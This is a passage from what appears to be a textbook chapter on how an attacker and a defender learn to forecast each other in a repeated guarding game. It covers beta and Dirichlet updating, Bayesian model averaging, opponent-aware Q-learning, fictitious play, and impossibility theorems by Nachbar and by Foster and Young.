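So far the attacker has forecast the defender's choices without seeing her act, apart from a single visible defence or a clue such as lights at night. Now suppose he finds out each morning where the guard was the night before. The defender doesn't know this, so she has no reason to react. How fast he should learn depends on what he thinks stays the same from night to night, which could be her habits, her way of deciding, or her values and beliefs.

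### Counting her choices

The simplest assumption is that she guards site 1 with the same probability every night, independently of what she did before. The attacker doesn't know this probability, so he gives it a beta distribution with parameters 6 and 4. Its mean is 0.6, and it works as if he had already watched her for ten nights and seen the guard at site 1 on six of them. After *x* more nights with the guard at site 1 and *y* with the guard at site 2, the parameters are 6 + *x* and 4 + *y*, and his forecast is the new mean:

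$$\pi_A(\text{guards site 1}) = \frac{6+x}{10+x+y}$$

If she guards site 1 six nights in a row, the forecast rises to 12/16, or 0.75, and he is indifferent between the sites. After a seventh night it is 13/17, or about 0.765, and he switches to site 2.

The attacker's choice tonight depends only on the mean of his prior, but the spread determines how fast that mean moves with new observations. Parameters of 60 and 40 also give a mean of 0.6, but he would have to see the guard at site 1 on 60 nights in a row for it to reach 0.75. With parameters of 0.6 and 0.4, seeing the guard there once raises it to 0.8. When observations are few, the strength of the prior can matter more than the data. The attacker can check that strength by asking himself how many nights in a row would change his mind.

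The attacker can also calculate the value of watching for another night before he attacks. With parameters of 6 and 4, waiting gains him nothing, because he will attack site 1 whatever he sees. After he has seen site 1 guarded six nights in a row, waiting does help. If the guard is at site 1 again, he attacks site 2 and expects a payoff of 0.765. If the guard is at site 2, his forecast probability that site 1 will be guarded drops to 12/17, and he attacks site 1 with an expected payoff of 0.88. His average expected payoff from waiting is 0.794, compared with 0.75 if he attacks at once.

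The attacker learns slowly when the defender's true probability of guarding site 1 is close to his threshold of 0.75. If she guards it nine nights in ten, his forecast should pass the threshold after about ten nights. If she guards it eight nights in ten, it should take about 30. But in the second case, each attack on site 1 instead of site 2 loses him an average of only 0.2, compared with 0.6 in the first.

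With more than two actions, a Dirichlet distribution takes the place of the beta. If $\alpha_i$ is the prior parameter for action $d_i$ and $x_i$ is the number of times he has seen it, Banks and colleagues give the forecast as

$$\pi_A(d_i) = \frac{\alpha_i + x_i}{\sum_j (\alpha_j + x_j)}$$

For example, suppose there are three sites with prior parameters 3, 2 and 1, and he has seen the guard twice at site 1, never at site 2 and four times at site 3. The forecast is then 5/12, 2/12 and 5/12. An action he has never seen keeps a positive probability, which also preserves the guarantee against dominated actions.

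Counting ignores the order of the guard's choices. If she alternates strictly between the two sites, the forecast settles at 0.5, and the attacker goes to site 1 every night for an average of 1.5. If he noticed the pattern, he could attack the unguarded site every time and average 2. To detect such patterns, he can keep separate counts of what she does after guarding site 1 and after guarding site 2, but each split leaves fewer observations in each group.

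Gallego, Naveiro and colleagues (2026), in *Opponent Aware Reinforcement Learning*, propose a compromise for modelling an opponent who remembers the last round. They make three forecasts of the opponent's next action, one from each player's last action and one from the current situation, and take a weighted average. With ten sites, the attacker would need to learn 100 distributions to cover every combination of last attack and last guard, but only 20 if he treated the two separately.

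### When he sees only part of what she does

Sometimes an attacker can learn about the guard only by attacking. With two sites and perfect guards, he can infer where the guard was from either result, but with imperfect guards he can only estimate the probability. As before, suppose an attack succeeds with probability 0.9 at an unguarded site and 0.2 at a guarded one. If he attacks site 1 and fails, Bayes' rule gives a probability of 0.48/0.52, or 0.92, that the guard was there. He should therefore add 0.92 to the count for site 1 and 0.08 to the count for site 2. His forecast for site 1 rises from 0.6 to 0.629, whereas a clear sighting of the guard there would have raised it to 0.636. If he succeeds, the guard was at site 1 with probability 0.25, and his forecast falls to 0.568.

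Splitting the count this way gives the exact forecast after one attack but only an approximation after several, because later results also change how he should interpret the earlier ones.

A defender who counts attacks can misjudge the attackers' preferences if she detects only some of the attempts. Suppose that intruders leave a trace only if they meet the guard, who is at site 1 on three nights in four and at site 2 on the rest. The defender has recorded 12 attempts at site 1 and 4 at site 2, but she had three times as many chances to notice an attempt at site 1. Dividing each count by the share of nights on which that site had a guard gives 12/0.75 = 16 and 4/0.25 = 16, so the attackers seem to have no preference. This correction works only if they choose without knowing where the guard is.

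### Learning which decision rule she follows

A player may consider several rules for how the opponent chooses, each with its own forecast. Ríos Insua and colleagues take a weighted average of these forecasts and use Bayes' rule to revise the weights as they observe the opponent's choices. Statisticians call this Bayesian model averaging.

Suppose that he considers three rules equally likely. She may toss a coin, play the equilibrium and guard site 1 with probability 0.75, or mean to guard site 1 every night but slip up one night in twenty. He sees four guards at site 1 and then one at site 2. The probability of that sequence is 0.5⁵ = 0.031 under the first rule, 0.75⁴ × 0.25 = 0.079 under the second and 0.95⁴ × 0.05 = 0.041 under the third. Rescaling these to add up to 1 gives the new weights:

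| | Coin toss (0.5) | Equilibrium (0.75) | Site 1 with slips (0.95) | Forecast for site 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.733 |
| After four guards at site 1 | 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.68 | 0.873 |
| After one guard at site 2 | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.27 | 0.752 |

The forecast has moved just past his threshold, so he should now attack site 2. An attacker who only counted, starting with parameters of 6 and 4, would have a forecast of 10/15 after the same five nights and would attack site 1. Neither has made a mistake, but they started with different beliefs, and five nights are too few to bring those beliefs together. The choice matters little to the attacker who averages over rules, since he expects 0.752 from site 2 and 0.743 from site 1.

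If she guards site 1 with probability 0.95, he needs about 21 nights of observations on average before they favour that rule over equilibrium by 20 to 1. Against an opponent who acts only once a year, he will mostly rely on his prior weights.

The third rule must allow for slips. If it predicted with certainty that she would guard site 1, a single night guarding site 2 would reduce the rule's weight to zero. Bayes' rule updates by multiplying, so the weight would then stay at zero whatever she did. Only the coin toss and the equilibrium would be left, and his estimate of the probability that she guards site 1, a weighted average of 0.5 and 0.75, could never exceed 0.75. Even if she guarded site 1 every night from then on, he would keep attacking it and gain nothing.

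With a slip rate of one in twenty, the third rule recovers quickly. Each further night with a guard at site 1 multiplies its odds against the equilibrium rule by 0.95/0.75, so three such nights put it ahead again. If the slip rate were one in a thousand, a single surprise would cut those odds by a factor of 250, and it would take 20 nights in a row with a guard at site 1 to restore them. A rule with a very small error rate is therefore nearly as fragile as one with none. Quantal response gives every action a positive probability, but that probability can also be tiny when the precision is high.

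Ríos Insua and colleagues suggest that the final weights can serve as a measure of each rule's validity, but they measure it only relative to the other rules on the list. If the guard alternates strictly between the sites, the weight on the coin toss approaches 1, even though her choices are completely predictable. The attacker should also check whether the leading rule describes what he has seen. In this case it doesn't, because a fair coin would almost never alternate between heads and tails for 20 nights.

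If two rules for the defender's behaviour give the same forecast, the attacker cannot tell them apart however many nights he observes. For example, a defender who plays the equilibrium looks identical to one who guards site 1 three nights in four out of habit. If site 1 became worth 9 to the attacker and the defender knew it, the equilibrium player would start guarding it nine nights in ten, while the other would carry on as before. The attacker can therefore learn more by observing the defender under varied conditions than by observing her for longer under the same ones.

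### Inferring values and beliefs from acts

The attacker can also use the defender's choices to learn about *v*, how bad losing site 1 would be for her, and *r*, the probability she assigns to an attack there. In the procedure with random utilities and probabilities, he drew many pairs of *v* and *r* and found her best choice for each. To update, he weights each pair by the probability that a defender with those values would have made the choices he observed.

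The forecast of 0.725 came from *v* ~ U(1, 5) and *r* ~ U(0, 1). If *v* and *r* never change and she always makes her best choice, she guards the same site every night. Seeing her guard site 1 once rules out every pair (*v*, *r*) for which site 2 is better, so the forecast rises to 1. If she guards site 2 the next night, no pairs are left. A decision rule without an error term has the same problem.

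Suppose instead that she picks the wrong site one night in ten. His forecast that she will guard site 1 is then 0.725 × 0.9 + 0.275 × 0.1 = 0.68 at the start, and seeing the guard there once raises it to 0.87. He changes his mind after one night, while the counting attacker needed seven, because he assumes that she has stable reasons for what she does. That assumption may be sensible if she has a settled policy, but it would be a serious mistake if she were moving the guard around to be unpredictable.

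Even this attacker learns little about *v* and *r* themselves. If she makes no mistakes, a guard at site 1 tells him only that *r* is greater than 1/(1 + *v*), or equivalently that *r*(1 + *v*) is greater than 1. His average for *r* rises from 0.5 to 0.63, and his average for *v* only from 3 to 3.14. Many different pairs explain the same choice:

| *v* | *r* | *r*(1 + *v*) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
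| 3 | 1/2 | 2 |
| 5 | 1/3 | 2 |

The first defender cares equally about both sites but is certain of an attack on site 1. The third thinks an attack there is fairly unlikely but would mind losing site 1 five times as much as losing site 2. Both guard site 1. Allowing for errors doesn't help to tell the defenders apart, because guarding site 1 is better than guarding site 2 by *r*(1 + *v*) − 1, which is the same for all three. Under quantal response with the same precision, they would therefore make the same mistakes equally often.

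This doesn't matter while nothing changes, since all three pairs give the same forecast. But suppose the attacker spreads a rumour that he is interested in site 2, and the defender lowers *r* to 0.2. A defender with *v* = 5 would still guard site 1, while the other two would move the guard. To predict the effect of the rumour, the attacker needs separate evidence about *v* or *r*, such as what the defender has paid to insure each site.

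The same difficulty arises for a defender who watches an attacker. In the example from Ríos Insua and colleagues of an attacker who either attacks or stays away, he attacks when his chance of success, as he sees it, is higher than *u*, his utility for staying away. An attack therefore reveals how these two numbers compare, but neither of them alone. Before she sees anything, the defender's average for *u* is 0.33. Using their distributions, we can work out what she should think after one attack:

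| What she sees | Probability she gave it | New average for *u* |
|---|---|---|
| An attack on an undefended site | 0.92 | 0.30 |
| An attack on a defended site | 0.43 | 0.13 |

The defender expected an attack on the undefended site, so seeing one changes her beliefs about the attacker little. An attack on the defended site suggests that he puts a very low value on staying away and is more optimistic about succeeding than she thought. Her average estimate of the probability he gives to success rises only from 0.25 to 0.28, though.

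If she leaves the site undefended and nothing happens, the same calculation raises her average for *u* to 0.75, assuming that someone was considering an attack that night. If there is only a 5 per cent chance of that, the average rises from 0.333 to just 0.335. Most quiet nights look the same whether she has deterred an attacker or never had one, so she learns about his values almost entirely from the attacks he does make.

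Ríos Insua and colleagues also suggest updating the opponent's beliefs as events accumulate. Suppose the attacker gives *r* a beta distribution with parameters 2 and 3, and he and the defender then learn of three attacks on site 1 by other people. The suggested update changes the parameters to 5 and 3, which raises his mean for *r* from 0.4 to 0.625. The mean should rise, but the size of the increase is doubtful, because the distribution describes what he thinks the defender believes, whereas the update treats it as a distribution for how often attacks on site 1 occur. How much three attacks change her opinion depends on how firmly she held it, which he has to judge separately.

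The defender's depth of reasoning is just as hard to infer from her choices. If she acts like a level-1 player, she may be unable to think further ahead, or she may be a capable strategist who assumes that attackers are naive. Chen, Fong and Lin (2023), in *Measuring Higher-Order Rationality with Belief Control*, separated these two explanations by having people play against computers they knew to be fully rational. People consistently showed higher levels of rationality against the computers. So a defender who learns that her attacker is more sophisticated than she thought may start to reason at a level she has never shown before.

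### Forgetting old observations

All these methods become slower to react as the record grows, which is a drawback if the defender changes. Suppose the attacker starts with parameters of 6 and 4 and sees the guard ten times at each site, in no particular order. His forecast is then 16/30. A new manager takes over for the defender and posts the guard at site 1 every night. If the attacker keeps counting as before, he won't switch to site 2 until the 27th night.

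Gallego and colleagues use a forgetting factor κ between 0 and 1. Before adding each new observation, they multiply all the existing counts by κ, so the total settles at about 1/(1 − κ). At κ = 0.8, the total is equivalent to about five nights of observations, and the attacker notices the new policy after four nights.

This also causes false alarms. Suppose the defender never changes and guards site 1 with probability 0.6. At κ = 0.8, chance runs of guards there will push his forecast above 0.75 on nearly one night in five. At κ = 0.95, this happens on about 3 per cent of nights, but he takes about 11 nights to notice the new manager. The right factor depends on how often he expects her to change, which he can't estimate from a short record. Multiplying the counts by κ also wipes out his prior. If his prior rests on good evidence that is still relevant, he can keep it separate and discount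 only the observations.

The weights on decision rules need a similar adjustment. One option is to assume that each night, with probability 0.05, she picks one of the three rules afresh. The attacker then multiplies each weight by 0.95 and adds 0.05/3 before the next observation. Even if a surprising observation has reduced a rule's weight to zero, the weight returns to about 0.017 by the following night, and later observations can raise it further.

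There is also reason to expect players to change rules of their own accord. *A Bayesian Level-k Model in n-Person Games* criticises standard level-k models as static. In its model, level-0 players adjust to past play, and the others revise their beliefs about their opponents' levels and reason at different levels over time. An attacker's weights may never settle on one level against such a defender, and her changes may be responses to his own behaviour.

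### Learning over many rounds

When a choice now affects the options available later, the attacker needs to forecast more than the defender's next move. For example, a failed attack on site 1 might lead the defender to build a wall there. Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time. Q-learning, one of its standard methods, keeps a table of the expected total future reward from each action in each situation.

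Gallego and colleagues add the opponent's action to this table. Suppose that the supported player does *a* in situation *x*, the opponent does *b*, the player receives reward *R*, and the next situation is *x′*. The program then updates its estimate for that combination:

$$Q(x,a,b) \leftarrow (1-\eta)\,Q(x,a,b) + \eta\Big[R + \gamma \max_{a'} \sum_{b'} \pi(b' \mid x')\,Q(x',a',b')\Big]$$

Here η is the learning rate, which sets how far one experience moves the estimate, and γ is the weight on future rewards. The sum averages over the opponent's possible next actions, weighted by the forecast. In situation *x*, the player picks the action *a* with the highest value of $\sum_b \pi(b \mid x)\,Q(x,a,b)$, apart from occasional random choices to explore. If nothing carries over from one night to the next, the program only has to learn the payoff table, and its choice reduces to the formula for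 choosing against a forecast.

Gallego and colleagues prove that these estimates converge to the correct values if the opponent's behaviour stays the same. They have no such guarantee for an opponent whose behaviour changes, so they rely on experiments for that case.

A player can forecast the opponent's actions in three ways. A level-1 player counts the opponent's past actions, and may give less weight to older ones. A level-2 player models the opponent as a level-1 player by running a second learning program, which it updates with the opponent's rewards. In the third method, the player keeps several of these models and learns which to rely on.

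#### Two boxes and an opponent who predicts

The main test comes from *AI Safety Gridworlds*, a 2017 collection of test environments. The player chooses one of two boxes, which hold rewards of 50 and −50. The opponent keeps a running estimate of how often the player chooses each box, giving more weight to recent choices, and puts the good reward in the box that the player chooses less. These are the approximate average rewards after learning, over 5,000 rounds:

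| Supported player | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Ordinary Q-learning, which ignores the opponent | −20 |
| Level 1, counting with κ = 0.8 | 0 |
| Level 2 | 40 |

The player who ignored the opponent kept returning to a box that had given a high reward, just as the opponent moved the reward. The level-2 player did well because it anticipated the move. Its model was wrong because it treated the opponent as a Q-learner with exactly opposite interests, but it was accurate enough to predict the move. Changing the size of the rewards it attributed to the opponent made little difference.

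In a harder version, the player has to walk through a room to reach a box and loses 1 for each step. Ordinary Q-learning again did badly. The level-2 player did well, though its results depended on how much it explored at the start. When it started by choosing at random no more than 10 per cent of the time, its average reward over five runs was between 41 and 49. When it started at 50 per cent, the average was about 15, with a standard deviation of 47, so some runs must have gone very badly.

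Reasoning at a higher level didn't always help. Two level-2 players each chose the boxes equally often and averaged zero, as in equilibrium. A level-3 player beat a level-2 opponent but failed to exploit a level-1 opponent, because it overestimated that opponent's level. The level-4 attacker in the two-site game made the same mistake against a level-1 defender and went to the guarded site. A player who kept both a level-1 and a level-2 model of the opponent, and learned how much to trust each, soon gave most of the weight to the correct one.

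#### Counting correct predictions

Gallego and colleagues learn these weights with a method simpler than Bayes' rule. Each model predicts one action. If the opponent takes that action, the model's count goes up by 1. If no model predicted the opponent's action, the counts stay the same. The weights are proportional to the counts.

They describe this as the standard Bayesian update for counts, which it would be if each action were labelled with the model that produced it. Without labels, two models that predict the same action both receive a full count for a single observation. If the opponent picked a model afresh each round, dividing one count between the models, in proportion to how likely each was to have produced the action, would be a better approximation. If the opponent follows the same model throughout, the correct update is the one in the example with three decision rules.

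In that example, the equilibrium rule and the rule with slips both make site 1 the more likely choice, so both predict it every night. The coin toss favours neither site, so suppose it never earns a count. If each rule starts with one count, then after the same five nights the coin toss still has 1 and the other two have 5 each. The forecast for site 1 is then 0.82, compared with 0.75 under Bayes' rule. More nights will never separate the equilibrium rule from the rule with slips, because this method records only which action is most likely under each rule, not how likely it is.

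A wrong prediction also lowers a model's weight very little. Suppose the defender guards site 1 every night, one model always predicts this, and another predicts it only 60 per cent of the time. Their counts of correct predictions grow in the ratio 100 to 60, so the worse model keeps a weight of about 0.375 indefinitely. Bayes' rule, with an assumed error rate of 5 per cent for both models, would favour the better one by about 130,000 to 1 after ten nights on which the other was wrong four times.

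The full update's confidence would be unjustified if neither model were right, which is a reason to consider the cruder method. That method never eliminates a model because of one surprise, and it needs no estimate of how often each model errs. But a player with only a few observations needs all the information they provide, so the full update, with a high assumed error rate, seems the better choice for such a player.

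#### Tests against other learning programs

Gallego and colleagues also had their learning program play repeated games of Chicken against other learning programs. Each player can yield or stand firm. If both yield, each gets 0. If only one stands firm, that player gets 1 and the other gets −2. If both stand firm, each gets −4.

No single level was best against both learning programs. WoLF-PHC, an established program from 2001, made a level-1 player yield but yielded to a level-2 player. The level-2 player expected LOQA, a 2024 program that tries to steer how its opponent learns, to yield as well. LOQA never did, and both ended up with −4. The player who kept several models recognised that LOQA was committed to standing firm, so it yielded and got −2, which is the best available reply.

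The last comparison used matching pennies, in which the supported player wins 1 if the two choices match and loses 1 if they don't. The rival method, MBOM, also imagines opponents at several levels and weights them by how well they fit what the opponent does. The equilibrium value is 0, and these are the average scores:

| Opponent | Several models (Gallego and colleagues) | MBOM |
|---|---|---|
| Never changes | 0.45 | 0.45 |
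| Learns in a simple way | 0.42 | 0.37 |
| Learns and reasons about the player | 0.86 | 0.14 |

The most sophisticated opponent was the easiest to exploit, presumably because a program that reasons in a fixed way is predictable to a player with the right model of it.

Two further experiments tested whether the approach extends to larger problems. In one, a defender divided two units of resources among three positions while two attackers chose where to strike. The defender again did better by counting the attackers' choices than by ignoring them. But both attackers followed the same rule and always struck the same position, so this was a weak test of the method against several independent opponents. In the other, two players collected coins on a grid with too many situations to list in a table, so the program estimated the values with a linear formula. A level-2 player still did better than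 an opponent who ignored it. The extra computing time is modest. In the two-box game, a run took 11 seconds for ordinary Q-learning, 26 at level 2 and 35 at level 3.

A real attacker will seldom have 5,000 rounds to learn from, and a human defender may not follow any of the models on the attacker's list. The level-2 method also assumes that each player sees the other's actions and rewards after every round. Gallego and colleagues acknowledge that this may not hold in security problems, but note that intrusion logs and forensic traces often show later what an attacker did and what damage it caused. They add that a player with noisy or delayed observations could put a probability distribution on the opponent's unseen actions without changing the rest of the method, but they leave a full version to future work.

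The argument for this assumption suits defenders better than attackers. A company can examine its own servers after a break-in, but the intruder can't read the company's logs. In the two-site game, the attacker may eventually find out where the guard was, but it is much harder for him to observe how much the defender felt she had lost. He would therefore have to guess her rewards before he could run a level-2 model of her.

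## When the opponent is learning too

The attacker who counted guards could treat the defender's habits as fixed because she didn't know he was counting. Now suppose she knows he started with parameters of 6 and 4, and that he attacks site 1 unless his forecast of a guard there is above 0.75. Every evening she can repeat his calculation, see where he will strike and post the guard there.

| Night | His forecast for site 1 | He attacks | She guards |
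|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.600 | site 1 | site 1 |
| 7 | 0.750 | site 1 | site 1 |
| 8 | 0.765 | site 2 | site 2 |
| 9 | 0.722 | site 1 | site 1 |
| 10 | 0.737 | site 1 | site 1 |
| 11 | 0.750 | site 1 | site 1 |
| 12 | 0.762 | site 2 | site 2 |

From night 8 the pattern repeats every four nights, and he never gains anything. The equilibrium mix would have brought him an average of 0.75 even if she knew his probabilities.

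His forecast is good by the usual standards, because it settles at 0.75 and she guards site 1 on three nights in four. He expects to gain at least 0.75 every night, because the better of the two attacks is worth at least that much whatever he forecasts. But she guards site 1 on exactly the nights when he attacks it, and he can't discover this by counting her choices.

He would do a little better if he tossed a coin whenever he was indifferent. She couldn't predict him on those nights, which are one in four, and he would average about 0.125.

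A cleverer updating rule, such as one that forgets old observations or averages over several models, doesn't help if the opponent knows that rule too, because she can compute the same forecasts. Nachbar gives a general version of this problem in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games* (1996, published 1997). For any rule that turns the record so far into a probability that the opponent will go left, there is a possible opponent who goes left whenever that probability is at most one half, and right otherwise. The rule then never gives her actual move a probability above one half. So no forecasting rule works against every possible opponent.

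The defender is as predictable as the attacker here. If the attacker realised what she was doing, he could attack the other site every night and average 1.5. But if she realised he had worked this out, she could catch him again.

### When both players count

Suppose instead that neither player anticipates the other. Each counts the other's past choices and plays the best response to that record. This is fictitious play, which George Brown proposed around 1950 as a way to compute equilibria. The attacker starts with parameters of 6 and 4, as before, and the defender starts with 1 and 1 for the attacker's choices between the two sites. Both choose site 1 when indifferent.

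| Nights | He attacks | She guards | His gain each night |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | site 1 | site 1 | 0 |
| 8–31 | site 2 | site 1 | 1 |
| 32–40 | site 2 | site 2 | 0 |
| 41–44 | site 1 | site 2 | 3 |
| 45–59 | site 1 | site 1 | 0 |
| 60–107 | site 2 | site 1 | 1 |
| 108–124 | site 2 | site 2 | 0 |
| 125–130 | site 1 | site 2 | 3 |

Over the 130 nights, she guards site 1 on 72 per cent of nights, he attacks it on 25 per cent, and he gains 0.78 on average. The equilibrium figures are 75 per cent, 25 per cent and 0.75.

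Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that this happens in every zero-sum game with finitely many actions. Each player's long-run frequencies approach the set of equilibrium strategies, and the average payoff approaches the value of the game. Her result doesn't imply that either player ever uses the equilibrium mix on a given night. In the table, both players choose a single action every night, in runs that tend to get longer. On every night from 60 to 107, the defender put the probability of an attack on site 1 at a quarter or more, and none came.

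Frequencies can mislead in another way when the game isn't zero-sum. Suppose two people want to meet at one of two equally good cafés but start with opposite guesses about where the other will go. Under fictitious play they can both switch cafés every day and never meet, while each one's record of the other approaches half and half. Those frequencies match an equilibrium in which each person picks a café at random, but at that equilibrium they would meet about half the time.

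In some games even the separate frequencies never settle. *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018) describes Lloyd Shapley's 1964 example, a variant of rock-paper-scissors in which a win scores 1 and a draw or loss scores 0. Suppose one player is winning with paper against rock. The loser eventually switches to scissors, the other then switches to rock, and the cycle continues. Each run of the same moves is longer than the one before by a roughly constant factor, so the latest run always makes up a large share of the record and the frequencies keep swinging. Because the players never draw, their combined payoff is 1 each round, compared with an average of 2/3 in equilibrium.

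Convergence can also be very slow. Theorists measure it by the gap, the total the two players could gain by best-responding to each other's record. Robinson's proof implies that after *t* rounds of a game in which the players have *m* and *n* actions, the gap is at most of order $t^{-1/(m+n-2)}$. For the two-site game that is $t^{-1/2}$, so cutting the gap to a tenth may take a hundred times as many nights. Samuel Karlin conjectured in 1959 that the rate is $t^{-1/2}$ in all zero-sum games.

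Daskalakis and Pan refuted this in *A Counter-Example to Karlin's Strong Conjecture for Fictitious Play* (2014), but their example needs players who break ties in a particularly unhelpful way. *Fast Convergence of Fictitious Play for Diagonal Payoff Matrices* (2019) argues that, with a fixed rule for ties, the conjecture holds in games that pay only when the two choices match. It still fails in general, because Yuanhao Wang found a game with ten actions, and no ties after the first round, in which the rate is only $t^{-1/3}$ (*Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play*, 2025).

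In November 2026, Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono proved in *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play* that the polynomial rate of convergence can be arbitrarily slow. For every whole number *k* ≥ 2, they construct a game with $(k+1)^2 - 5$ actions per player in which the gap to equilibrium shrinks at a rate of $t^{-1/k}$. They start from rock-paper-scissors and repeatedly add actions that lengthen the cycles of play. With *k* = 4, each player has 20 actions, and cutting the gap to a tenth takes about 10,000 times as many rounds. So an attacker should not count on reaching equilibrium frequencies within any realistic contest just because both sides learn from experience.

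### Priors that include the truth

Fictitious play uses the beta or Dirichlet update, so each player assumes the other chooses with the same fixed probabilities every night. Both are wrong, because each is responding to the other's past choices. Players with better priors might do better.

Kalai and Lehrer (1993), in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, showed when players who are learning about each other end up playing close to a Nash equilibrium. Their players repeat a game forever, see every action and value future payoffs less than present ones. They know their own payoffs but needn't know anyone else's. A strategy is a complete plan that specifies a choice, or probabilities for each choice, after every possible history of play. Each player has a prior over the other's plans and best-responds to it. The crucial condition is that each prior contains a *grain of truth*, meaning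 that it gives some positive probability, however small, to the plan the other player is really following.

Under these conditions the players learn to predict each other, and eventually they play almost as they would in an approximate equilibrium of the repeated game, where no player could gain more than a small amount by changing plan.

The two-site game shows why a grain of truth is powerful. Suppose the defender's plan always picks a definite site, and the attacker gives this exact plan a prior probability of 0.01. Her record is certain under this plan, so the probability he gives to the whole record never falls below 0.01. That probability is the product of his nightly forecasts for the site she guarded. Whenever he attacks the guarded site, he gave a guard there a probability of at most 0.75, so the product falls by at least a quarter. Since 0.75¹⁷ is less than 0.01, he can run into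 the guard at most 16 times, however long the contest lasts.

The second half of Kalai and Lehrer's argument connects correct prediction to equilibrium. If both players predict correctly and best-respond, neither can gain much by changing plan. Each may still be wrong about how the other would have reacted to moves that nobody made, but Kalai and Lehrer show that some approximate equilibrium leads to nearly the same play as theirs.

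The attacker who met the guard every night must therefore have given her plan no weight. His beta prior covered only defenders who guard site 1 with a fixed probability, and she was not one of them. He could add her plan to his prior, but this would change his forecasts and hence his attacks. A different plan would then catch him, and he may have left that one out too.

In some games the players can avoid this chase. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) describes a set of plans for the repeated version. A player following one of these plans cooperates until some fixed round, or until the other player defects, and defects from then on. The best response to any prior over these plans is also in the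 set, so if both players give weight to every plan in it and best respond, each player's prior includes the plan the other is following. This no longer holds if we add tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move, because the best response is then outside the set.

### Nachbar's theorem

Nachbar asked whether players could meet Kalai and Lehrer's condition just by being open-minded. He supposes that each player has a set of plans that count as conventional, such as all those that a short computer program could carry out. The players prefer conventional plans when these are at least as good as any other. He then imposes two requirements:

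- *Prediction:* whenever both players follow conventional plans, each learns to predict the other.
- *Optimisation:* each player has a conventional plan that is a best response to his or her beliefs.

If both held, the players would choose conventional plans, learn to predict each other and approach equilibrium.

The sets must also be neutral, so that nobody builds the equilibrium into them beforehand. Neutral sets don't depend on the payoffs, on which player is which, or on what the actions are called. They don't shrink when a player gains an action. If they contain a plan, they also contain trivial variants of it, such as one that goes right wherever the original goes left. If they contain a plan that randomises, they also contain a non-random plan that always picks an action the randomising plan might have picked.

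Nachbar proves that with neutral sets, no beliefs can satisfy both requirements in a two-player game without weakly dominant actions if the players care little enough about the future. In many games the result holds however patient they are. A sufficient condition is that a player who is outguessed every time gets less than they could guarantee by mixing. The two-site game meets this condition, since an outguessed attacker gains 0 instead of 0.75, and an outguessed defender loses at least 1 instead of 0.75.

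The proof resembles the story of the anticipated attacker. For any definite plan in his set, neutrality ensures that her set contains a plan for using the same calculations to always guard the site he is about to attack. If he can learn to predict that plan, he will eventually see that his own plan is a mistake, so it can't have been a best response to his beliefs. Randomising plans can't be best responses either, because a randomising plan is optimal only if every definite plan it might produce is also optimal. According to the published abstract (1997), each player ends up with a strategy that the other was certain he or she would not use.

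Nachbar's own example is matching pennies. Each player thinks the other may always show heads, always show tails or toss a fair coin. Suppose both show heads in the first round. From then on, the player who wants to match always shows heads, the player who wants to differ always shows tails, and the matcher loses every round. After the second round, the matcher has seen both a head and a tail, which rules out everything except the fair coin. Heads and tails are equally good against a fair coin, so the matcher sees no reason to change, although anyone watching would see a reason to switch to tails.

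Nachbar claims that failures like this can't be ruled out, not that they must occur. His argument depends mainly on neutrality, which he defends by arguing that a cautious player who takes a plan seriously shouldn't ignore a trivial variant of it. His later *Beliefs in Repeated Games* (2003) extends the theorem to a more general diversity condition.

Norman (2022), in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, replies that the prediction requirement is too strong, because players need to be able to learn only the other side's *optimal* play, not every conventional plan. With this change, learning is possible in many of the games that Nachbar's theorem covers, including coordination games. The criticism seems reasonable, but the result is less encouraging for an attacker and a defender, who, unlike players trying to coordinate, do not want to be predicted.

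### Foster and Young's theorem

Another impossibility result requires no assumption about priors. *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (Foster and Young, 2001) starts with a two-player zero-sum game in which every equilibrium gives positive probability to every action, as in the two-site game. Before play begins, a small random amount, drawn independently from a continuous range, is added to each payoff. Each player knows the range and their own payoffs, but not the other player's payoffs. The players then repeat the game forever, maximising expected utility exactly and forecasting each other's behaviour using only the actions they have seen.

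If the random amounts are small enough, then with probability 1 at least one player never learns to predict the other, and play never comes close to equilibrium. A player learns to predict if the average squared error of their forecasts shrinks to zero. Each player forecasts the probabilities with which the other will choose each action, not the action itself.

The idea is easiest to see when players care only about the current round:

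1. If both players make definite choices and both predict well, each knows roughly what the other will do. But no pair of definite choices in the two-site game suits both players, so one of them must be randomising.
2. A player who maximises expected utility exactly randomises only when two actions are exactly equally good. If success is worth *V* to the attacker at site 1 and 1 at site 2, this means that *V*(1 − *q*) = *q*, where *q* is his forecast of a guard at site 1.
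3. After ten nights there are 4¹⁰, or about a million, possible records, so *q* can take at most about a million values. The chance that a *V* from a continuous range fits one of them exactly is zero.
4. The same is true after any number of nights. So nobody randomises, and somebody's forecasts keep going wrong.

Patient players are harder to handle because they might randomise now to gain in later rounds. Foster and Young show that good prediction would require both players to randomise for many rounds in a row. This again requires an exact equality between payoffs, which has probability zero.

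They point out that an observer may still see equilibrium frequencies, as in fictitious play, so their theorem doesn't contradict Robinson's. The theorem also depends on perfect rationality. A player who sometimes picks a slightly worse action, as in quantal response, can randomise without being exactly indifferent. *Learning, Hypothesis Testing, and Nash Equilibrium* studies players who are almost rational in this sense. Each player holds a hypothesis about their opponents, tests it often against recent actions and replaces it when it fails.

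### Plans that can reason about each other

For two decades nobody had a large set of plans that contained its own best responses. Leike and colleagues proposed one in 2016, using a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions of the form "does this program output 1 with probability greater than *p*?", even about programs that themselves consult the device. A program could ask which of its own outputs is more likely and then give the other, which would make any fixed answer wrong. The oracle avoids this contradiction because it may answer at random when the probability is exactly *p*. If it answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 half the time, so the probability is exactly ½ and the random answer is allowed.

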